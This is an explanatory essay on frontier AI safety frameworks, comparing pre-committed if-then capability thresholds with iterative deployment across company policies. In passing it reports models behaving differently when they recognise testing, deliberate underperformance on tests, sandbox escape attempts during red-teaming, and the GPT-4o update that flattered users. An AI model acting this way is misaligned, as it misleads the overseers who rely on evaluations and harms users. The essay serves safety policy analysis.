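# Pre-committed Contingency Branches and Iterative Recalibration in Frontier AI Safety Plans

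## Frontier AI safety plans and two ways to prepare for unknown capabilities

In a frontier AI safety plan, a company that builds the most capable AI models explains how it will find and limit severe risks from them, including risks from abilities that no model has shown yet. One broad approach is to fix the response in advance, so that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place or hold the model back. The other is to release models in steps, watch what happens and adjust. Most plans combine the two, and much of the dispute about them is about how much of each to use.

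### Models, tests and safeguards

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day, which is roughly how *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "frontier AI". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026) sets no minimum size or computing power for the frontier, and lets the boundary move as models improve and as people give them new tools and permissions. The frontier moves fast. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, recalls that large language models were essentially chat windows in September 2023. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code, operate a computer and carry out many steps of a task on their own.

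A capability evaluation is a test or study of what a model can do. Some are simply sets of questions with known answers. Red-teaming takes more effort, because specialists attack the model to find ways to make it misbehave. In an uplift study, researchers give some people a task with the model's help, give others the same task with only a baseline such as internet access, and compare how well each group does. A low score on any of these can mislead. The testers may have prompted the model badly, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

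A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, vet customers, and close the accounts of criminals. They also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief could use them to remove its training to refuse.

A safety framework is a company's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks with these tools. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and called it a responsible scaling policy. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, and four more joined later. Twelve have published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI, Cohere, Magic, Naver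 and G42. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, gave the same total in March 2026.

The twelve documents vary in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are harsh for a practice barely two years old, but the gaps are real. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller, updated frameworks of five leading companies still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and did not always make clear who decides. The documents also matter more now that lawmakers have begun to build on them. California's Senate Bill 53 lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies the means to check it, and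 Ziosi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

### The planning problem

Anthropic says its policy tries to deal with risks that are "not present at the time the policy is written" but could emerge quickly. This is hard because new abilities sometimes surprise even the people who train the model, and strong safeguards take a long time to build. A company that waits until it has seen the danger may have no safeguards ready. Studies are also slow. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biological work, and found that stronger models were already available by the time such studies finished.

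Governments face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues call it the evidence dilemma, because acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. By November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues could cite newer evidence of models finding and exploiting unknown software flaws and breaking into outside databases, which had been hypothetical risks not long before. But evidence about one ability is little help in predicting when the next will appear.

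Planners use the term deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on the probabilities, on what causes what, or on the value of the outcomes. A roll of the dice is uncertain but not deeply so, because everyone agrees on the odds. Whether AI will help people make biological weapons is deeply uncertain. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that forecasts of AI progress differ by orders of magnitude. Experts also disagree about what makes these weapons hard to build. A good AI adviser would remove the main obstacle if it is knowing what to do, but may change little if it is getting the materials. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky acknowledged that tight controls on supplies such as synthetic DNA might keep these weapons out of reach even for someone with expert advice. People also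 disagree about how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against the large benefits of openly available models.

A plan that rests on a forecast can fail badly under such conditions. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Mengesha and colleagues write that the preparations did little good against COVID-19 because they did not allow for people who spread a virus without symptoms. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes two ways forecast-based policy fails. Either the parties cannot agree on the assumptions and nothing happens, or they trust the assumptions too much and the future turns out differently.

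Both approaches to AI safety planning are meant to reduce dependence on forecasts. A company that fixes its response in advance has to name the capability it is preparing for, but doesn't have to predict when it will arrive. If a company instead learns from releasing its models, it doesn't need to name the capability beforehand, as long as it notices the danger in time.

### One dangerous ability, two plans

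Suppose that a future model might be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

The Carnegie Endowment primer works through this case using the fixed approach, which it calls an if-then commitment. The ability is coaching a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky describes this person as college-educated but without deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. If a model has this ability, the company may offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A company that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

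All of that is written down beforehand, but a surprising amount is left to judgement. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has the ability, since it would mean asking volunteers to build and release a weapon. Testers have to pick a substitute, such as laboratory work on a harmless microbe or a set of biology questions. Somebody has to judge how much the substitute proves, whether the filters are good enough, and how much damage counts as catastrophic, which the primer leaves open. Under voluntary frameworks, the company's testers, managers and sometimes its board make these judgements. Karnofsky hoped that outside auditors, and eventually regulators, would take over some of the checking.

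A company that relied on iterative deployment, meaning release in steps with corrections along the way, would write a different plan for the same model. The plan might list the groups who get access and in what order, starting with the company's own staff and a few vetted laboratories. It would specify which kinds of use staff will monitor, how often they will review the results, and how the company can restrict or withdraw access. Bengio and colleagues list staged release and controlled online access among the standard ways to keep such options open. The people running the release would decide from the evidence when to tighten the biology filters or cancel the next stage, instead of following conditions set in advance. They might see things that no tester had thought of, such as users splitting a forbidden question into a dozen innocent ones.

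The biological case shows the weakness of this second plan. If the first clear sign of trouble is an outbreak, the lesson comes too late, and if the company has published the weights, it cannot recall them. The World Internet Conference accordingly recommends different treatment for different harms. It wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release and set thresholds in advance where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, and it favours sustained monitoring and early adjustment where effects build up slowly. The Carnegie Endowment primer makes nearly the same distinction, conceding that if-then commitments suit discrete catastrophes better than harms that accumulate over many small incidents. On this point the two approaches compete less than they first appear to, though it is hard to choose between them when nobody can tell beforehand which sort of harm a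 new ability will bring.

### Thresholds and triggers

A car's fuel warning light comes on before the tank is empty so that the driver has time to find petrol. In this analogy, the empty tank is the threshold, the point at which the present arrangements no longer suffice. The light is the trigger, the observation that starts the response, and it has to come on while there is still time to respond.

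How early the fuel warning light must come on depends on how fast the car burns fuel and how far away the next petrol station may be. A car that burns 8 litres per 100 kilometres needs 6 litres to reach a station 75 kilometres away, so the light must come on with at least 6 litres left. If the station may be twice as far away, the light must come on with at least 12 litres left. In general, the reserve needed equals the rate of change multiplied by the lead time, which is the time needed to notice the change, decide and act (measured here as distance). The gauge reading is a signpost, a quantity the driver monitors to judge whether the trigger is near.

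The same calculation applies to AI. Suppose a company needs twelve months to secure its model weights against theft and produces a stronger model every six months. If it starts work only when a model has the dangerous ability, it will finish a year late. The trigger has to go off two models earlier, on a model that is not yet dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment primer provides for this with a "buffer", which means the company acts when tests suggest that the ability is near, before it is clearly present. Google DeepMind's framework likewise includes early-warning evaluations with "alert thresholds", which are in fact triggers, as the field uses these terms loosely.

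A driver can read the remaining fuel from a gauge and knows roughly how fast the car burns it. AI developers, by contrast, have no agreed scale for how close a model is to being able to coach someone in making a weapon, and no reliable estimate of how fast models are approaching that point. Anthropic met this problem when its models began to pass most of the quick biological tests. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". In May 2025 it switched on its stricter safeguards, named ASL-3 after its scale of AI Safety Levels, for relevant models. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers added protections in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a danger threshold.

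In those cases the trigger worked even though nobody could establish whether the model had reached the threshold, which is a point in favour of acting early. But a company that acts on ambiguous tests will sometimes burden a harmless model with costly protections, and it will have a hard time persuading competitors or governments to act on such tests too. Anthropic reports the second difficulty.

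### Three questions about any plan

Safety plans range from fixed to iterative, and a company's label is a poor guide to where its plan lies. It helps to ask what the company has fixed, when it fixed it, and who may change it.

A company can specify in advance which conditions call for a response without specifying the response. The first version of Google DeepMind's framework named critical capability levels but, as the Carnegie Endowment primer observes, left the safeguards at each level to be decided case by case. At that time, OpenAI and Anthropic tied particular levels to particular responses. A company can also specify very little about danger and a good deal about procedure. Anthropic's 2026 policy commits it to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, with conclusions that depend on what the staff find.

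Even a single plan can set some requirements in advance and leave others for later. In 2023 Anthropic wrote detailed requirements for the two safety levels it expected to need soonest, ASL-2 and ASL-3. It deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it understood what such models would be like. The 2026 version goes further. Williams and Freund note that it specifies safeguards only for the next capability level, because the company now considers it "overly rigid" to do so for more advanced ones.

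The company that wrote a plan can usually change it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and four of them followed version 3.0 of February 2026. California's law does not stop such revisions, but it requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). A commitment that a company can rewrite on those terms is a good deal weaker than even exact wording suggests. The same commitment would be much more binding if a regulator had to approve each change.

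Where a company should place its plan on this range depends partly on what it gains by committing before it knows the danger, and partly on what it can learn from release that testing would never reveal, and at what risk to the public. Climate planners have faced a similar choice for years. They use a method called adaptive pathways, which maps out sequences of actions and the conditions for switching from one to another. It is an open question whether this method has worked, and whether sea level rise is similar enough to growing AI capabilities for the lessons to apply. Planners can measure sea level, but it is far from clear that anyone can write a sound trigger for an AI capability that nobody yet understands. AI that speeds up AI research is a severe test of the idea. Companies will also rewrite their plans as they learn, and outsiders need a way to tell whether a change reflects something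 the company learned or is just an excuse. If only some parts of a plan should stay fixed, it is also an open question which ones.

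## If-then commitments: what is fixed in advance and why

A company that intends to keep an if-then commitment has to decide which capability triggers it, how to test for that capability, which safeguards the capability requires, what to do if those safeguards are late, who makes the decisions, and when the company may drop the commitment. Published frameworks differ mainly in which of these the company has specified.

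### The parts of a commitment

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six "tripwire" capabilities that might justify an if-then commitment. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, and the others are mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. One of the hacking tripwires is a useful example because OpenAI has since announced that a model reached a similar threshold.

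One of Karnofsky's tripwires is the ability to dramatically speed up the discovery of new, high-value software flaws, or of exploits, which are working methods of attacking through those flaws. He looked for capabilities with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion of damage, or at least a real chance of causing more than $100 billion. NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that relied largely on two exploits, did an estimated $10 billion of damage, and he thinks annual losses could reach tens of billions if such exploits became far more common. He admits that the case for this tripwire is probably weaker than for some of his others. He also looked for capabilities whose safeguards are hard to build, because a company that can remove a danger quickly and cheaply should just do so.

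Someone still has to replace "dramatically" with a numerical threshold, such as twice or ten times the present rate of discovery. The choice depends on how much risk the company is prepared to accept, so testing cannot settle it.

Most tests in 2024 were much easier than the dangerous tasks they stood in for, so passing them did not show whether a model was dangerous. Karnofsky therefore pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test that a company could run within a year or so. To test whether a model helps people find and exploit software flaws, the company would give professionals who do this work early access to the model, teach them to use it well, and see whether they became much faster. If they did, no harder test would be practical, and Karnofsky argues that the company should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability. Testers can also work backwards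 from the limit eval to tests of the required skills that are easier to run, since a model that lacks those skills will fail the limit eval too.

The safeguard is harder to specify for this capability than for weapons advice, because a model that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for the people who fix them. Karnofsky suggests that the company measure how much the model helps each side before releasing it widely or building a stronger one. Depending on the result, the model may need protection against misuse and theft that can withstand state-backed groups. Because part of the "then" is to measure the model's effects, this commitment is much less definite than "if X, then Y" suggests.

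Without the delay clause, the company has only said that it wants safeguards. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, the clause covers development as well as release, because thieves can steal an unreleased model.

Karnofsky's December paper deliberately omits enforcement and accountability, so it does not cover who decides or when a commitment lapses. The primer addresses some of this with outside audits and an escape clause, which lets a company stop keeping its commitments if someone who has made none is close to building a more capable model. Karnofsky has a stake in these arrangements. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI. He also argues, against the companies' immediate interest, that regulators should end up stricter with AI developers than the developers would be on their own.

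### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, set numerical requirements for testing. Staff had to evaluate models every three months, devote 1% of computing power to elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can), and keep a sixfold buffer in scale between the models they tested and a dangerous one.

Anthropic removed most of these numbers in version 2.0, of October 2024. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, the company explains that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that nobody knew how large the buffer should be. Version 2.0 instead required full testing after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", or after six months of accumulated improvements in how people use and fine-tune a model. Effective compute is a measure of progress that counts better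 algorithms as if they were extra computing power.

Version 2.0 also dropped the naming of tests in advance. Instead, it required Anthropic to make the case that each new model was still well short of every threshold. Staff had to map the ways someone might misuse the model and test it without its safety training, because attackers might get round that training or steal the weights. They also had to forecast how much better it might do by the next round of tests. If they could not make the case, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This burden of proof may be the most valuable part of the policy. It allowed Anthropic to switch on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without having shown that any model was dangerous.

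By version 2.2, the policy had four thresholds:

| If a model can... | Anthropic must have... |
|---|---|
| significantly help people with a basic science background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 protection against misuse and theft |
| substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 protection, which Anthropic had not yet defined |
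| fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 protection against theft, and a written case that it has dealt with the risk of models pursuing aims of their own |
| dramatically accelerate the growth in AI capability | at least ASL-4 protection against theft, and probably more |

For ASL-3, Anthropic wrote several pages of requirements. To guard against misuse, it had to build defences in layers, show through red-teaming that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help, and close new loopholes quickly. To guard against theft, it expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security or related work. The security standard covered theft by criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not by governments that single out Anthropic or, from version 2.2 on, by employees who can get access to the systems that process the model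 weights.

If the safeguards were late, Anthropic could use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or passing some topics to a weaker model. If no substitute was good enough, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the concern was theft. It would also pause training any model at least as capable as one it could not yet secure. Anthropic added that these stronger steps "should rarely be necessary".

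The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence was good enough. Before acting on a decision to go ahead, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults, but the policy did not require either body's consent. The board did have to approve changes to the policy.

A footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic rewrote most of this structure in version 3.0 (February 2026).

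### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) graded models low, medium, high or critical in four risk areas. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

The second and current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it could open unprecedented ones. At High, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys the model, and at Critical it must have them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the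 board oversees them.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also narrowed the list of dangers by moving persuasion out of the framework and leaving it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. As a result, the framework has no if-then commitment for one of Karnofsky's six tripwires. OpenAI listed several other concerns for further research, including models that deliberately do badly in tests. According to the same post, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it first confirms the change in circumstances, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and judges that it will not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

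The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the second version weak as a commitment. It points out that a High rating requires security controls in all three areas, plus safeguards against misuse for biology and cybersecurity, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to a Critical rating. As a stopgap, OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified them.

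Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is the fourth version since May 2024. Google DeepMind defines a fixed set of "critical capability levels" and commits to checking for them throughout a model's life and to preparing plans for reducing the risk when a model reaches one. In the first version, it promised that if safeguards were late, it would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols" such as better early-warning tests. This alternative to pausing made its delay clause much weaker than Anthropic's.

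Later versions are more specific about the danger and the assessment. Google DeepMind (2025) defined the critical levels more precisely and added explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it introduced "tracked capability levels" in some domains. The outside analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes these and a stricter security standard, but finds the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on the company's own judgement.

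Governments have asked for much the same parts. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and publish what they would do when a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". These are thresholds of risk, whereas the companies' frameworks mostly use thresholds of capability. The two can differ because a capable model behind strong safeguards may pose little risk. The commitments let each company decide what it finds intolerable, although they ask for input from trusted outsiders, including home governments where appropriate. In its progress report, *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), OpenAI cited the framework it had already published in 2023 and described it as a "living document"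 grounded partly in iterative deployment.

### Why a good plan may not survive

The most general argument for binding oneself in advance comes from economics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem called time inconsistency. They showed that a plan can be the best one available when someone makes it but not when the time comes to act, even though nobody has learned anything new or changed their aims. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody lived on a flood plain, so it announces that it will build no flood defences there. But once there are houses on the plain, defending them is worth the cost. People foresee that the government will give in, so they build, and the government ends up paying for defences it never wanted because it could not bind itself to refuse.

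Suppose an AI company's product division could build good safeguards for $20 million if it started work in January, and that releasing the model in December without them would bring an expected loss of $200 million from accidents and lawsuits. The directors announce that they will not release the model without safeguards. By December the safeguards are not ready, and waiting six months for them would cost $300 million in sales, so the directors do better to release the model and accept the expected loss of $200 million. The head of the product division can foresee this in January, and so spends the $20 million on something else.

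Now suppose the directors cannot go back on their word. The head of the division compares $20 million with $300 million and pays for the safeguards, and the model is released on time. If everybody believes the company will enforce a delay clause, it may never have to. The directors could order the spending themselves, but until the release is near they may find it hard to tell real safeguards from ones that are only for show.

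The time inconsistency argument depends on nobody learning anything between January and December. If testers discover in June that the model is harmless, dropping the safeguards is sensible, and a rule that forbids it does damage. AI companies learn a great deal in a year, so time inconsistency is a strong reason to fix in advance what happens when safeguards are missing, but a much weaker reason to fix the details of a test.

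### Judgement under pressure

Kydland and Prescott's argument would hold even for directors with perfect judgement. Real directors may also judge evidence worse when a lot of money depends on the answer and a rival is about to release a product. Somebody who writes the rule a year earlier does not know which product it will delay, so has less reason to bend it.

But a developer that sets commitments early knows less when it makes them. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as grounds for stricter safeguards. A year later, Anthropic concluded that this ability, at the level it had originally considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and kept it only as a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. If a model had reached the old threshold before the policy changed, Anthropic would have had to choose between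 taking a burdensome precaution it no longer believed in and breaking its commitment.

Defenders of early commitment can answer that a company should specify the danger and the level of protection in advance, and choose the tests later. Anthropic did this in version 2.0, and was probably right to. But the change gives executives back much of the judgement that the commitment was meant to remove, at the moment when they are under the most pressure. The commitment then depends mainly on the burden of proof, which is effective only if somebody is willing to tell the chief executive that the case for safety is not good enough.

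### What outsiders can check

A written promise gives outsiders something to hold the company to. For example, in a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, had left out some basic elicitation techniques, and in one domain had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe. Anthropic could identify these small failings only because its first policy contained exact requirements. It responded by making the policy more flexible and tracking compliance better. This flexibility allows better tests, but with fewer exact requirements, there are also fewer lapses that anyone could identify.

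The more important parts of a commitment were harder to check. OpenAI's first framework used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which can be read in many ways. Anthropic had a more precise list of worrying weapons-related capabilities but treated it as sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government safety institutes. That is reasonable, since such a list could help an attacker, but it means the public cannot tell whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic also planned a roughly annual third-party review, but it covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed a report without assessing whether its conclusion was correct.

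Karnofsky offers limit evals as a partial remedy. A company that publicly describes its hardest test gives outsiders a fairly clear idea of the capability it has in mind. They could then ask whether the company ran the test and what happened. For weapons, the company might have to keep the details of the task secret, but it could still publish the success rates of people who used the model and people who did not.

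### Deadlines and common ground

Companies also say that commitments help them plan. A security team that knows it must protect the weights before a model reaches a certain capability can ask for staff and money now. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that several teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time. Managers may find it easier to spend on a safeguard when the alternative is a delayed product, as in the $20 million example.

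Nobody knows when this deadline will fall, though, because the capability may arrive next spring or in five years. A deadline also draws effort towards the dangers that somebody thought to write down, and Karnofsky concedes in the primer that these may turn out not to be the important ones. He answers that many dangers call for the same protection. A company that has secured its weights against theft for fear of biological weapons has also secured them against people who want the model for hacking. This argument is convincing for theft but less so for misuse filters, which a company has to build around particular subjects.

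In 2024, much of the appeal of if-then commitments was the hope that people who disagreed about AI risk could agree on them. Someone who expects dangerous models within two years and someone who thinks they will never arrive can both accept a rule that applies only if such models appear. The first expects the rule to require important safeguards soon, while the second expects it to require little more than some testing. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called the approach "worldview-agnostic" for this reason, and saw it as a way to make "evidence-based" policy without waiting for a catastrophe to provide the evidence.

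But people who disagree about timing often disagree about other things as well. The primer acknowledges that those who think the risk is huge and imminent may find no buffer wide enough, since no test can fully rule out a dangerous capability. Others hold that nobody can weigh the costs and benefits of an innovation in advance. People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from finding software flaws. Anthropic declined to set a threshold for hacking in version 2.2 partly because defensive uses might make stricter safeguards unnecessary, whereas OpenAI set two thresholds. It is also easy to agree to a rule while its condition seems remote, but an optimist who accepted it believing it would never apply may well dispute the test once a model has failed it.

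Even so, such an agreement has some value because it obliges both sides to say what evidence would change their minds. The tests are also worth having, whatever one thinks about timing.

### A promise with no enforcer

The claim that a promise changes what a company later does is the hardest of these to prove, because nobody can observe the same company without the promise. The best case so far comes from OpenAI, which determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra, one of its upcoming models, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and began to monitor all use of Astra with tools. It estimates that its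 monitoring increases the computing power needed for the work it covers by roughly 20%.

OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was Critical. With suitable tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This is close to the capability Karnofsky sketched in 2024. OpenAI had written a threshold for it before the model existed, and slowed down at considerable expense when the model arrived.

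This evidence is ambiguous, however, because OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, and the other was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A company with no framework might also have paused after such an incident. And since OpenAI had never specified the safeguards for Critical, it had to work out much of its response after the model existed, which a commitment in advance is supposed to prevent. It paused some work and let the rest continue under new controls. Whether this satisfied the promise to halt development until it had specified safeguards depends on when the new controls counted as a specification, which OpenAI itself decided. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported in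 late September that the company was still working on a way to codify its new practices.

Sceptics object that a company makes all these promises to itself. No court will fine it for breaking one alone. The Seoul commitments had no penalty either, and by METR's count, not every signatory has published a framework. Transformer, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety testing, argued that companies will ignore their promises unless they are forced to keep them, especially under intense competitive pressure. Karnofsky largely agreed in the Carnegie Endowment primer, where he did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run.

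Such a promise still has some force, because employees may resign or complain if their company breaks it, and customers and legislators may notice. Anthropic tried to strengthen this pressure in version 2.2 by letting staff report breaches anonymously and by ruling out contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. In the example above, the directors preferred to release because delay would cost $300 million and release only $200 million, so they would keep their promise if breaking it cost them more than an extra $100 million. A week of bad press may not cost that much, but a large fine or the loss of half the research staff might. The penalty needed grows with the commercial gain from release, so unenforced promises are least reliable for the most valuable models. This is a good argument for enforcement, and some American states have begun to write frameworks into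 law.

Enforcement in one country would not restrain rivals elsewhere. If careful companies hold back and careless ones do not, the careless ones may end up with the most capable models. Escape clauses are meant to address this. A company that promises to hold back whatever its rivals do gives them no reason to do the same. If it promises to hold back only as long as they do, a rival gains less when it stops holding back. But this works only if everyone can see which companies have stopped, and companies know little about the safeguards on one another's unreleased models. Under both Anthropic's clause and OpenAI's, the company that wants relief from its own promise also judges whether its rival's safeguards are good enough.

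## Iterative deployment: what is learned by releasing models and when that is safe

An if-then commitment covers only the dangers people anticipated when writing it. Iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps and making corrections along the way, is meant to catch the others. OpenAI has championed this approach since 2019, so much of the evidence comes from its own successes and failures.

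### From GPT-2 to staged training

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It published a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse and studied how readily people believed the text. They found no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may have been unnecessary, or it may have been low-stakes practice for handling more dangerous models.

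Staging gave OpenAI limited control in this case. Anyone could copy the weights of each version once it was out, so if OpenAI had received bad news in June, it could have cancelled the August release but not undone the one in May. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights and let people use the model over the internet, which allowed it to change the model or cut off a customer after release.

OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it very hard to plan "in a vacuum". It favoured wide use of its models, but said it was growing more cautious as they approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. It said it would change its plans considerably if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits.

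OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) said that the company now expected the first AGI to be one of a series of steadily more useful systems. In this "continuous world", the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. If a dangerous system might instead appear suddenly, OpenAI reasoned, a developer should treat today's models with far more caution than their abilities seem to deserve, as it had treated GPT-2. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, objected that the caution had been justified at the time and was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He seems to be right, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and looked for problems between them.

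By 2026 some of the worst problems were occurring inside OpenAI, and the company moved the first steps of deployment there too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes a safety review before each move from one stage to the next. During research, models train without live internet access, and teams of models try to break out of the isolated environments, or sandboxes, that contain them. Before employees get a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees may then use it with access to the internet and company systems, and OpenAI examines the alerts from their use before it releases the model to anyone else.

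In September, OpenAI also argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Iterative deployment began in 2019 as a way to publish a model, but the process now starts during training.

### Revising a model, a safeguard or a plan

People who favour an "iterative" approach may want to iterate on different things. A company can release a series of models and use each to improve the next. It can keep the same model and adjust the filters and monitors around it. Or it can revise its safety plan, which it could do every month without releasing a model.

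In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that a mature understanding of AI risk could easily take decades, and that companies should meanwhile publish rough if-then commitments, try them out and improve them. He compared these to a "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a firm can offer to find out what is wrong with it. Nuclear regulators can quantify a limited set of accidents that would damage a reactor core, and drug regulators usually require trials that measure predefined effects on health. Nobody could do the same for AI-assisted weapons, because there were no dangerous models to study and no past incidents to count.

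Karnofsky was arguing for the early release of risk-management practices, though this language makes the article easy to misread as a defence of releasing models early. The commitments he had in mind would sometimes stop a company from releasing a model. He asked critics to worry less about these documents' lack of rigour and more about how often companies revised them and whether they ever settled the open questions they had listed.

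He recognised that governments would find this harder, because every change to a law is a new political fight. He suggested laws that require measures such as outside audits but leave the details to companies, and public institutes that start with limited powers. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly urged governments to agree on some safeguards now and strengthen the rules as they learn.

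Karnofsky's argument is strong because a bad draft of a plan is usually easy to correct. A company can replace a clumsy testing schedule a month later without anyone being hurt, which may not be true of a bad model. But a plan for preventing catastrophe gets very little feedback until a dangerous model exists, whereas a product gets it from customers every day. Much of what Anthropic learned from its policy's first year, for example, was about how to schedule and design tests. This was useful, but it could not show whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

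### Five assumptions

The case for releasing models in steps rests on five assumptions:

1. Use reveals problems that tests miss.
2. The first harms are small, and the company notices them.
3. The company can reverse what it has done.
4. It can correct models and safeguards faster than new capabilities arrive.
5. It will act on bad news, even when that is expensive.

Releasing a model in steps adds little safety unless the company can see a problem, can reverse it, and is willing to do so.

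### What use reveals

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, that the update had done well in its standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. The tests OpenAI used to approve a launch did not include one for flattery, and the company promised to add one.

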